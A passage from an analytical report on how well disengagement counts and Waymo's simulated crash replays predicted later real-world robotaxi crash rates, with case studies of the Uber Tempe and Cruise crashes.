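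Using the table as a safety ranking would put Zoox three times ahead of Waymo while leaving out most of Waymo's driving. Companies had to report disengagements only under testing permits, and Waymo's commercial service runs under a deployment permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million miles a year, compared with 3.3 million in the table.

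### What changes the count besides danger

The first reports were hard to compare because the companies' disengagements happened for different reasons. ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* lists 625 disengagements in 942 miles for the car-parts supplier Bosch, or one every mile and a half. Bosch said that all of them were planned tests. Delphi, another supplier, had about 397 in 16,662 miles. In 28 of those, the driver took over as a precaution near pedestrians or cyclists, and another 212 came from trouble identifying road markings or traffic lights. Bosch's rate was 28 times Delphi's, but if Bosch's account is right, the difference has nothing to do with how well the cars drove.

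The Robot Report points out that, in practice, each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. The rule's text covered only technical failures and takeovers that safety required. But when the California DMV abolished the reports, it wrote that companies had been required to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

The number of disengagements also depends on the test drivers. Suppose two teams each drive a million miles with the same software on the same streets, and each team encounters three software mistakes that would cause a crash if the driver didn't take over. One team takes over at the first sign of trouble, 200 times in all. The other waits longer and takes over 50 times. Both teams prevent all three crashes, but the first reports four times as many disengagements.

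Harder streets also produce more takeovers, and the reports don't include enough information to correct for this. Companies gave the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody can calculate separate rates for motorways and city streets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considered a limit on disengagements tied to the human crash rate. This seemed feasible at first because the lowest rate it found for 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles and the trend was promising. But it listed the missing road types and the differences in reporting as problems. It also noted that a company testing a new component will probably have a different rate from one testing a finished system.

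Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The fall could reflect poor technology, as Consumer Watchdog argued, but it could also have occurred because Nuro put new equipment on the road or moved to busier streets. Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, but it had only 20 disengagements, so a few more would have changed the average substantially. One more each month would have cut it to about 37,900 miles.

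A car with nobody in the driver's seat doesn't produce comparable disengagements. When its planner makes an error during a merge, no test driver can take the wheel, so the error either has no consequences or ends in a crash. Companies drove 552,895 driverless test miles in the 2024 reporting year, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). They drove 4.192 million the next year, nearly half of all test miles. Adding those miles to the supervised ones would lower the disengagement rate even if the software had not improved.

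### Comparing takeovers with crashes

Feng and colleagues, who developed the method for making crashes more frequent in simulation, compared a 2021 disengagement rate of about 2.0 per 100,000 miles, or 20 per million, with a crash rate of 1.9 per million miles for human drivers. This comparison makes the automated cars look about ten times worse.

The disengagement rate counts takeovers, while the human rate counts crashes. If one takeover in ten would otherwise have ended in a crash, the cars would crash about as often as people do, but if it were one in a thousand, they would crash about a hundredth as often. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nobody took over, such as when another driver hits a waiting robotaxi from behind. The human rate matches the one Kalra and Paddock used for reported crashes across the United States, while the test cars drove only where their developers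 chose to test them.

In two studies of California crash reports, most autonomous-mode crashes happened without a disengagement. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 305 reports that companies filed with the DMV between December 2019 and November 2022. In 145 of them, the crash happened in San Francisco and the car was driving itself or had been until just before the impact. The system was still engaged in 119 of these crashes, or 82%. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) linked California's crash reports with its disengagement reports and found a disengagement in about 35% of autonomous-mode crashes. The 2024 study found a smaller share, 18%, perhaps because it relied only on the descriptions in the crash reports.

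*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared crash reports with the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019. It found that some disengagements described in companies' crash reports were missing from their disengagement reports.

These findings link individual crashes to individual takeovers. They don't show whether a company with a lower disengagement rate also has a lower crash rate, which a developer would need to know before using takeovers to check a simulator. Even a direct comparison of the two rates from supervised testing would be hard to interpret, because a crash that the test driver prevents leaves no crash report. In the example of the two teams, suppose the second team's drivers sometimes wait too long and one of the three crashes happens. The team with four times as many disengagements would then have fewer crashes, although both were testing the same software.

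### Cruise and Waymo

Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had disengagement rates within 5% of each other in 2020. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise. Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo had driven 271 million rider-only miles by June 2026.

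The 2020 figures did not predict this divergence in the companies' records. That is weak evidence against disengagements as a measure of safety, because it involves only two companies, and both changed their software in the intervening years. Permit decisions also depend on how a company behaves after a crash.

Waymo's figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that fewer disengagements mean safer cars. Its distance per disengagement fell from 29,945 miles in 2020 to 19,234 in 2025, which means disengagements per mile rose 56%. Over the same period, it built a driverless service that was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The most likely explanation is that the test fleet's work changed. Once Waymo runs a commercial service in a district, the service's miles no longer appear in the reports, and Waymo can use its supervised cars to test places and features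 that aren't ready.

### Replaying each takeover

Waymo addresses this problem by replaying each disengagement in counterfactual simulation, as if the software had kept driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure step by step.

1. Engineers give the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data. The software version that was driving at the time then drives the simulated car for the next few seconds.
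2. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the engineers check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as one of them.
3. If it does, a model of human collision avoidance replaces that road user's recorded movements. The simulated person notices that something unexpected is happening and, after a response time, brakes or swerves within human limits.
4. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate the likely injuries from the type of road user, the speed and the angle of impact.

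Schwall and colleagues give an example of why the third step matters. A car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing. The real driver behind had no reason to brake, so the recorded vehicle drives through the car unless the human model makes it brake.

Replay largely removes the effect of cautious test drivers. For the two teams above, it should show three crashes in each team's takeovers, because the first team's 150 extra takeovers would end without contact. It also provides an estimate of the prevented crashes, which crash reports leave out.

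Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. That share doesn't apply to California's counts, because the study defines a disengagement more broadly, as any event that switches off automated driving. In 2019 Waymo's supervised cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, and 27 of their disengagements ended in contact when simulated. If those were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. In California the next year, Waymo reported one every 29,945 miles. The places and years differ, but a gap of more than a hundredfold must come mostly from the definition. California's count leaves out most of the harmless takeovers, so a larger share of the disengagements it includes would probably have ended in contact.

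### How people would have reacted

The replay results depend heavily on the human model in the third step. Waymo calibrated its models on recorded collisions and near-collisions and uses different ones for lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. In the published results, each model produced a single response to a given situation, although real people's responses vary.

The number of collisions a simulation predicts after a takeover can depend on the reaction time it assumes for the driver behind. For example, two cars travel at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, with 15 metres between them. The automated car in front brakes to a stop, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay. By the time both have stopped, the gap has shrunk by 15 metres for every second of delay. A driver who reacts in 0.9 seconds stops 1.5 metres short, while one who takes 1.1 seconds hits the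 car in front. If one driver in five takes longer than a second, ten such takeovers would lead to two collisions on average. A simulation would predict none if its driver always reacted in 0.9 seconds, and ten if its driver always took 1.1 seconds.

The order of the steps may also bias the result. Engineers use the human model only after they find an overlap with the recorded movements, so it can remove a contact but will rarely add one. Suppose the simulated car slows down where the operator drove on. A real pedestrian might take that as a signal to cross, but the recorded pedestrian stays on the pavement, so the engineers find no conflict.

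Sometimes the engineers have to judge how a particular driver would have reacted. In one replay, a car came the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped, but the replay ended in a collision because the engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. An alert driver might have swerved. Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as "informative, but not definitive" and expect future models to change some of their outcomes.

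They also chose not to replay the 2019 takeovers with newer software. Engineers had already used those events to improve it, so good results would have been misleading.

None of the public evidence here shows that a higher simulator score predicts fewer disengagements from one software version to the next. California didn't require companies to include the software version or any simulation results in their disengagement reports. Waymo's paper combines a whole year of driving, so it doesn't separate one version from another. Xiaomi's comparison of six software versions had a suitable design, but it covered two specific faults, not disengagements in general.

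### What California requires now

California DMV abolished disengagement reports after accepting the industry's argument that test drivers often take over for routine reasons. The companies had an interest in ending an unflattering ranking, but Bosch's planned tests suggest their argument had some merit. Consumer Watchdog had earlier defended the reports as a way to see the state of the technology. The state's new rules, adopted in April 2026, replace the reports with several other sources of information. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires monthly reports, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect.

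| Report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs someone to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher |
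| Miles | Distance in autonomous mode, with separate totals for supervised and driverless testing |

Companies must report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations". They can't omit a failure just because a simulated replay ended without a crash, so the count doesn't depend on their assumptions about human reactions.

The new definition still leaves room for judgement. Suppose the cameras, computers and brakes all work, but the planner misjudges the gap in front of a lorry and the test driver takes over. A company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The form's list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, so the department may expect companies to report such cases. If they don't, the count will exclude some of the takeovers that matter most for predicting crashes.

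Hard braking leaves less to interpretation because the thresholds are numerical, but braking hard for a child is good driving. Companies must therefore report what kind of object triggered the braking, or that the system recognised none. Braking for nothing can be dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. A study cited by the California State Assembly found that 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

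Immobilisations measure disruption more than danger, but companies must report them, along with miles and crashes, for commercial services as well as for tests. The department will therefore be able to calculate each company's crash rate per mile, which it couldn't do from the federal crash reports alone. Outsiders can do the same only if the department publishes both miles and crashes, and companies may ask it to withhold confidential business information.

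## Whether later crash records bore out simulated predictions

Waymo has the most complete public record for checking simulated crashes against real ones, because it publishes both its crashes and its driverless mileage, and it released some of its simulation results before it had driven most of those miles. Its simulations included replays of takeovers, reconstructions of fatal crashes and thousands of staged emergencies.

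### What the replays predicted in 2020

Schwall and colleagues listed every contact that Waymo's cars had, or would have had according to simulated replays of takeovers. The list covered 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. They counted any touch, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, and found 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated.

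| Expected severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Possible injury, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts had also happened on the road, but the impact would have been harder if the test driver had not taken over, so Waymo counted the simulated version. Simulation produced 13 of the 17 contacts with a chance of injury. In all eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag, another road user had made a mistake. In one simulation, an articulated lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and the Waymo vehicle braked from 44 to 31 miles per hour before they collided.

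Over the 6.2 million miles, this comes to about 7.6 contacts per million miles, including 1.3 severe enough to trigger an airbag. There were no severe injuries, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the rate is probably below 0.5 per million miles, while human drivers in Phoenix have about 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Schwall and colleagues said the distance was too short to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

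### Waymo's software in other people's fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, used past crashes between human drivers to study severe crashes without waiting for new ones. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a city near Phoenix where Waymo now carries passengers. Then they reran each crash in simulation, replacing one driver at a time with Waymo's software.

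In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash, and avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to that move. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8%, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, turned out much as before.

The perfect result for initiators partly results from the test's design. If the original driver ran a red light, software that stops at red lights prevents the crash. That is a real benefit, but a collection of human crashes can't include the ones that only the software would cause. If human drivers had ten fatal crashes over some distance, and the software would avoid nine of them but cause three new ones over the same distance, the reconstructions would show a 90% reduction, while fatal crashes on the road would fall by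 only 60%.

The responder result is a better test of driving skill, but it rests on only 39 cases, so the true share of avoided crashes could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 92%. Scanlon and colleagues also simulated each crash from a single reconstruction based on police reports, and they warned that the software's performance might vary. They made one prediction that could be checked against later records, which was that many of the remaining crashes would be hits from behind.

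### An attentive driver as the pass mark

Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers tested the software in emergencies caused by other road users. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger. They acknowledge that all real drivers sometimes look away.

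The model's response time comes from recordings of human drivers whose eyes were on the road. The faster the surprise develops, the sooner the modelled driver reacts. Engineers can make the test stricter by subtracting a fixed amount from every response time, and they used shorter response times for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. In each scenario, the model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps whichever works best, an advantage no human driver has.

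Waymo sorted the scenarios, more than 13,000 in all, into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. A better result with pedestrians couldn't make up for a worse one with vehicles cutting across the car's path. The software met this standard in all 35 groups.

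Before each launch, Waymo also repeated about 70 of the scenarios on a test track, using soft dummies. It required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as occurred on the track. This rule guards against a simulator that understates collisions, but a simulator that produced twice as many as the track tests would also pass. The track tests covered only pedestrians and cyclists, whereas just over half of all the scenarios involved vehicles.

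The pass doesn't translate into a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues say they didn't intend it to. They didn't weight the scenarios by how often each occurs, and they chose cases that would separate good drivers from poor ones, so they had little reason to add easy or hopeless ones. Their collision count also leaves out crashes in which the car is stationary or another vehicle hits only its rear, and the later crash record contains many of both.

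Their check for missing scenarios is relevant to Koopman's argument about omitted hazards. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers on the road and found that their library didn't cover 106 (25%) of them. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a new way. Waymo added scenarios to fill these gaps. The 25% is a share of events, not of risk, but few published figures show how much a large, carefully built test can leave out.

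### The first million driverless miles

Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, reported 20 contacts over the first million miles with nobody at the wheel. Nobody reported an injury, and nine of the contacts caused no damage. The Waymo was stationary in 55% of them, and 40% involved parking. Only two were serious enough to meet the criteria for a national database of crashes that involve a police report and a tow.

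The rate of 20 contacts per million miles is 2.6 times the rate of 7.6 in the 2020 data. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Taken at face value, this comparison shows that the replays predicted far too few contacts.

The comparison isn't a fair test, though, because the cars drove in different places and the software had changed since 2019. The 2020 data came from Phoenix's suburbs, while the first million miles included parts of California. Kusano and colleagues found eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in Chandler, and 34% more street parking. A car that often stops beside parked vehicles gives other drivers more chances to bump into it.

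Differences in definition affect the comparison of total contacts less than the comparison of severe ones. Both papers count minor touches, but the 2020 paper identifies serious contacts by whether an airbag would deploy, while the later paper uses police reports and tows. The 2020 airbag rate would imply 1.3 serious contacts in a million miles. The count of two crashes in the national database's class is close to that, but agreement was easy to achieve with so few events.

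The absence of injuries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Waymo's injury-crash rate has since settled at about 0.67 per million miles, and at that rate there is a roughly even chance of no injury crash in a million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues put the rate at 0.41 after 7.1 million miles. That estimate is based on about three crashes, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2. A developer who had calibrated a simulator to it would have predicted about 40% too few injury crashes.

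### Airbag crashes by type

Waymo's newest data can be compared more closely with the 2020 paper, because they include crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, much the same class as in the paper. In Phoenix, where Waymo has now driven 92 million driverless miles, the rate is 0.30 per million miles, less than a quarter of the 2020 rate of 1.3.

The airbag-crash rate from the 2020 data was almost equal to the current human benchmark for Phoenix, 1.32. A forecast based on the replays would therefore have had Waymo matching human drivers on these crashes, but its recorded rate is 77% below theirs. The 2020 data led to too low a figure for all contacts and too high a figure for airbag crashes, so no single correction factor could have fixed both.

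The types of crash help show where the difference lies. The human column below gives Waymo's estimate of how many crashes of each type average drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, across all its cities.

| Crash type | 2020 data, real and simulated (6.2 million miles) | Waymo's record to June 2026 (271.3 million miles) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 5 | 12 | 241 |
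| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 2 | 34 | 57 |
| Head-on | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Sideways, as in lane changes | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| Single vehicle | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Secondary crashes | not listed separately | 19 | 30 |
| All others | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The simulated predictions held up most clearly for single-vehicle crashes. In 2020 Waymo found no case, real or simulated, in which its car left the road or hit a fixed object. Six years later, it still had no single-vehicle crash in which an airbag deployed, whereas human drivers would have had about 54.

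The 2020 data and the Chandler study also correctly indicated that front-to-rear crashes would remain a problem. In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts in the 2020 data, another vehicle hit the Waymo. The later record shows a reduction of only 41% for front-to-rear airbag crashes, compared with 95% for those with crossing or turning vehicles. An independent study summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

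The prediction was wrong about crossing and turning crashes. They made up five of the eight airbag-level contacts in 2020 but only 12 of the 79 on record. Their rate per mile fell by a factor of about 18, while the rate for front-to-rear crashes fell by a factor of less than three. Among contacts of all severities, 14 of the 29 simulated ones in 2020 involved crossing or turning vehicles, but only one of the 18 real ones did. None of the 20 contacts in the first million driverless miles happened at an intersection.

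One explanation is that the simulations were too pessimistic, perhaps because real drivers brake or swerve more effectively than the modelled ones. Another is that the predictions were right and Waymo acted on them. Its engineers add each takeover to a library of scenarios and test later software against it, so they are likely to fix the types of crash that the simulation reveals. These fixes would make an accurate prediction look too pessimistic. Separating the two explanations would require comparing each prediction with the crashes of the same software version.

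The reductions by crash type have at least been stable. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians than human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles. At 271.3 million miles, the reductions are 96% and 93%. The two sets of data overlap, but about four-fifths of the miles in the larger set are new.

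### A count from outside the company

Waymo produced all the predictions above and most of the comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research body, made its own count from federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 736 crashes remained after the researchers removed duplicates, cases in which automated driving was off and incidents that weren't crashes.

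They then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash counted if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. That left 22% of the 736 crashes, including 64 by driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

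The sorting involved judgement, but errors in it are unlikely to explain the whole difference. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes over that distance. The researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 Waymo crashes for its true rate to be that high. Their result is also more favourable than an early one from the company. Waymo's 7.1-million-mile study found a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 comparison of crash types.

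City by city, IIHS and Waymo agree less well.

| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes to 2024 | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

Austin is the easier exception to explain because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024, so IIHS had few miles and few crashes to work with. That early data is too sparse to show whether Austin was more dangerous for Waymo. Waymo has since driven 21 million driverless miles in the city.

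The San Francisco result is harder to interpret. IIHS counted all crashes that people would normally report, while Waymo's column includes only those with an injury, and a car could have many minor crashes but few injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weak result may come from inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police.

The human benchmark also varies more between cities than Waymo's crash rate does. Waymo's injury-crash rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five of its cities, while the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate would be a 73% reduction instead of 90%.

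Part of that variation is real, because dense streets are more dangerous and Waymo weights its benchmarks towards the districts where its cars drive most. Part may come from differences in how often people report crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported in every city, but acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

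### Whether the average driver is the right standard

Streetsblog USA's headline calls the human safety bar "way too low". The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can beat it and still crash where a careful driver wouldn't. Waymo's tests before release use the attentive driver described above as the benchmark. Waymo says it can't do the same for its crash record, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

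Comparisons of insurance claims can also account for the age of the vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of Waymo's claims with those of human drivers. Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower than those of drivers in general and 86% lower than those of drivers of the newest vehicles. Its bodily injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage, but these figures still don't separate attentive drivers from distracted ones.

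Checking whether a simulator predicted a car's crash rate requires no data on human drivers, so the choice of human benchmark does not affect the result. That choice matters for deciding whether the car is safe enough.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has long said that it makes this kind of check. In 2020 it wrote that monitoring after a launch shows whether its cars meet the measures on which it based its approval. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point in its account of how the company approves new software.

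Waymo lists twelve release criteria, including the predicted number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. It calculates this number from real and simulated collisions and near-collisions, drawn from testing and earlier driverless service, and compares it with a human benchmark and earlier releases. Other criteria cover collision avoidance, traffic rules, cybersecurity, cars that stop where they shouldn't, and behavior around pedestrians and cyclists. A safety board weighs all twelve together without a formula and can limit a release to certain cities or a maximum mileage.

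Using earlier driverless miles should make the prediction much better than it was in 2020, when Waymo had only 65,000 of them. It also makes the prediction a weaker test of simulation, because a company that has seen 180 injury crashes can forecast the next release's safety fairly well by assuming that little will change. The simulator then has to predict only the effect of the changes.

Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo compares predicted rates with observed ones, but they omit the targets and the predicted rates, so readers can't tell how close the predictions were. Waymo's public safety data don't show this either. The company describes the data as validating its release process after the fact, but they combine many versions of the software and compare its cars with human drivers. A car can be much safer than the average driver even if its developer's prediction was wrong by a factor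 of three.

Waymo now drives enough to show whether simulated predictions of minor and moderate crashes are accurate. Its total rose from 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026, an average of nearly four million a week. If one software release ran across the fleet for eight weeks, it would cover about 31 million miles and have around 21 injury crashes at the current rate. If the simulator had predicted ten, the error would be obvious. The fleet would be expected to have less than one serious-injury crash over the same period, which is too few to test predictions of those crashes.

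Waymo also chooses which predictions to publish, because no federal rule requires it to release them. Outsiders can check its crash data, since federal rules require it to report crashes and it lists the report numbers. It released a full year of replays for 2019, but the public can't tell whether those were typical of its later predictions.

### A simulated rate that matched

Some researchers have directly compared simulated and recorded crash rates, though for traffic in general rather than for one company's cars. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) tests two models of the random variation in how people drive. One uses a bell curve, in which extreme behaviour almost never occurs. The other uses a shifted power law, in which extreme behaviour is still rare but much more common than under the bell curve.

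With the bell curve, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. Real drivers, who have about two crashes per million miles, would have had about 70 over that distance. With the power law, the simulated rate was 3.1 crashes per million miles, which didn't differ significantly from the real one. The simulated rate for automated vehicles was lower than for human drivers, at 1.3 per million miles, which is consistent with the road record.

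The evidence that the power law succeeded is less convincing than the strong evidence that the bell curve failed. If the researchers used the same statistical test for both, their published result implies that they simulated only about 1.3 million miles and recorded four crashes. That is compatible with a true simulated rate of roughly 0.8 to 8 crashes per million miles.

The result is still relevant to Waymo's 2020 replays, in which the modelled people never varied their response. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that some simulated near misses might have been collisions if the other driver had been distracted.

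### Tesla, Aurora and Waabi

Other companies' crash reports don't allow even the rough comparisons possible with Waymo's. IIHS found 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo (with and without test drivers), 50 for Cruise, ten for the robotaxi company Zoox and ten for all other companies combined. IIHS calculated no rates for the others because only Waymo had disclosed its driverless mileage.

The study also ended in December 2024, before Tesla opened its robotaxi service and Aurora began running driverless lorries. The other companies' ten crashes therefore include none from either service, so the counts can't be used to judge how safe the two services are or to check any simulation results from their developers.

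Waabi's main claim, a realism score of 99.7%, is about the paths of simulated lorries, not how often real ones will crash. A low crash rate wouldn't confirm the score, because a company can build a safe lorry with a mediocre simulator, and a single crash wouldn't refute it. The direct check would be to recreate each crash or near-crash in Waabi World with the same software and see whether the outcome is the same.

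Aurora has published the framework of its safety case, which Favarò and colleagues cite as an example of openness about structure and topics. To test a prediction, outsiders would also need the predicted crash rate, the software version it applied to and the miles later driven with that version.

Researchers can compare the mix of crash types even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files federal reports on driverless operation. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, their share of the total shrinks, so changes in the mix show which types have improved most. This could test a forecast such as Waymo's that its cars would still be hit from behind. But the mix doesn't show the overall crash rate, because a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

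## Road failures that testing before release did not prevent

Unlike crash rates, investigations of individual failures sometimes show why testing missed a fault, because they record what the software detected and did next. A fault can get past a simulator because the simulator doesn't include the situation or models it wrongly. The simulator may also produce a bad result that the company doesn't act on. Companies rarely publish the simulation results that would show which of these happened, so outsiders have to rely on recall filings, regulators' orders and crash investigations.

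### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a test driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The test driver was looking at a phone. The software classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a marked crossing. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent needless emergency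 stops delayed braking for a second. By a rough calculation, braking hard as soon as the software detected the collision would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to below 20.

The NTSB also described two simulations that engineers ran after the crash. Uber fed the recorded sensor data to a revised version of its software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off while its software was driving. The Volvo system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

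So a simulator could readily reproduce the scene. The replay is still weak evidence about the revised software in general, because Uber's engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber's simulation results from before the crash aren't public. Its designers hadn't planned for people crossing mid-block, which suggests that its tests probably didn't include them either.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers as contributing factors. Uber was relying on the driver to catch what the software missed, and simulating the software alone could not have shown that the driver would fail to do so.

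### Cruise, 2022 to 2023

In June 2022, a Cruise car turning left in San Francisco stopped in the junction because its software predicted that an oncoming car in a turning lane would turn right. The oncoming car was speeding and went straight, hitting the Cruise car. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car had lost track of the bus's front section and kept predicting the bus's movement from that section's estimated position. After each crash, Cruise changed the software and filed a recall with NHTSA, the first covering 80 cars and the second 300. Cruise's simulator very likely included oncoming cars and buses, since both are common in traffic, but perhaps not a car going straight from a turning lane or a bus with its front half hidden. Cruise's test results for these situations aren't public.

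A crash on 2 October 2023 ended Cruise's driverless service in California. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after such a collision. The woman's legs were still in view of one camera, but the software didn't recognise them as part of a person.

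Cruise recalled 950 cars. It estimated that with the old software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so the absence of one before October would have been poor evidence that the hazard was absent. A simulator could have reproduced the sequence if someone had thought of it and let the run continue after the impact, since a test that ends at first contact can't show what the car does next. Cruise's results from before the crash aren't public.

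California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown it video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for the company, found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a failing internet connection, but hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. It didn't find that they had intended to deceive, and it blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. If Cruise had reported the crash fully, it might have kept its permits, perhaps with restrictions.

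Cruise had at least one warning from its simulations and kept its driverless cars in service. In November 2023 The Intercept reported on internal documents in which Cruise's staff discussed how its cars behaved near children. From simulations, the staff concluded that they couldn't rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child in a situation where a careful human driver would have taken more care. Cruise replied that it had estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child in 300 million miles and had since improved the software. No crash with a child followed that could test the estimate, so the documents show that Cruise knew of a weakness, but not that its simulator estimated the risk correctly.

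### Waymo and stopped school buses

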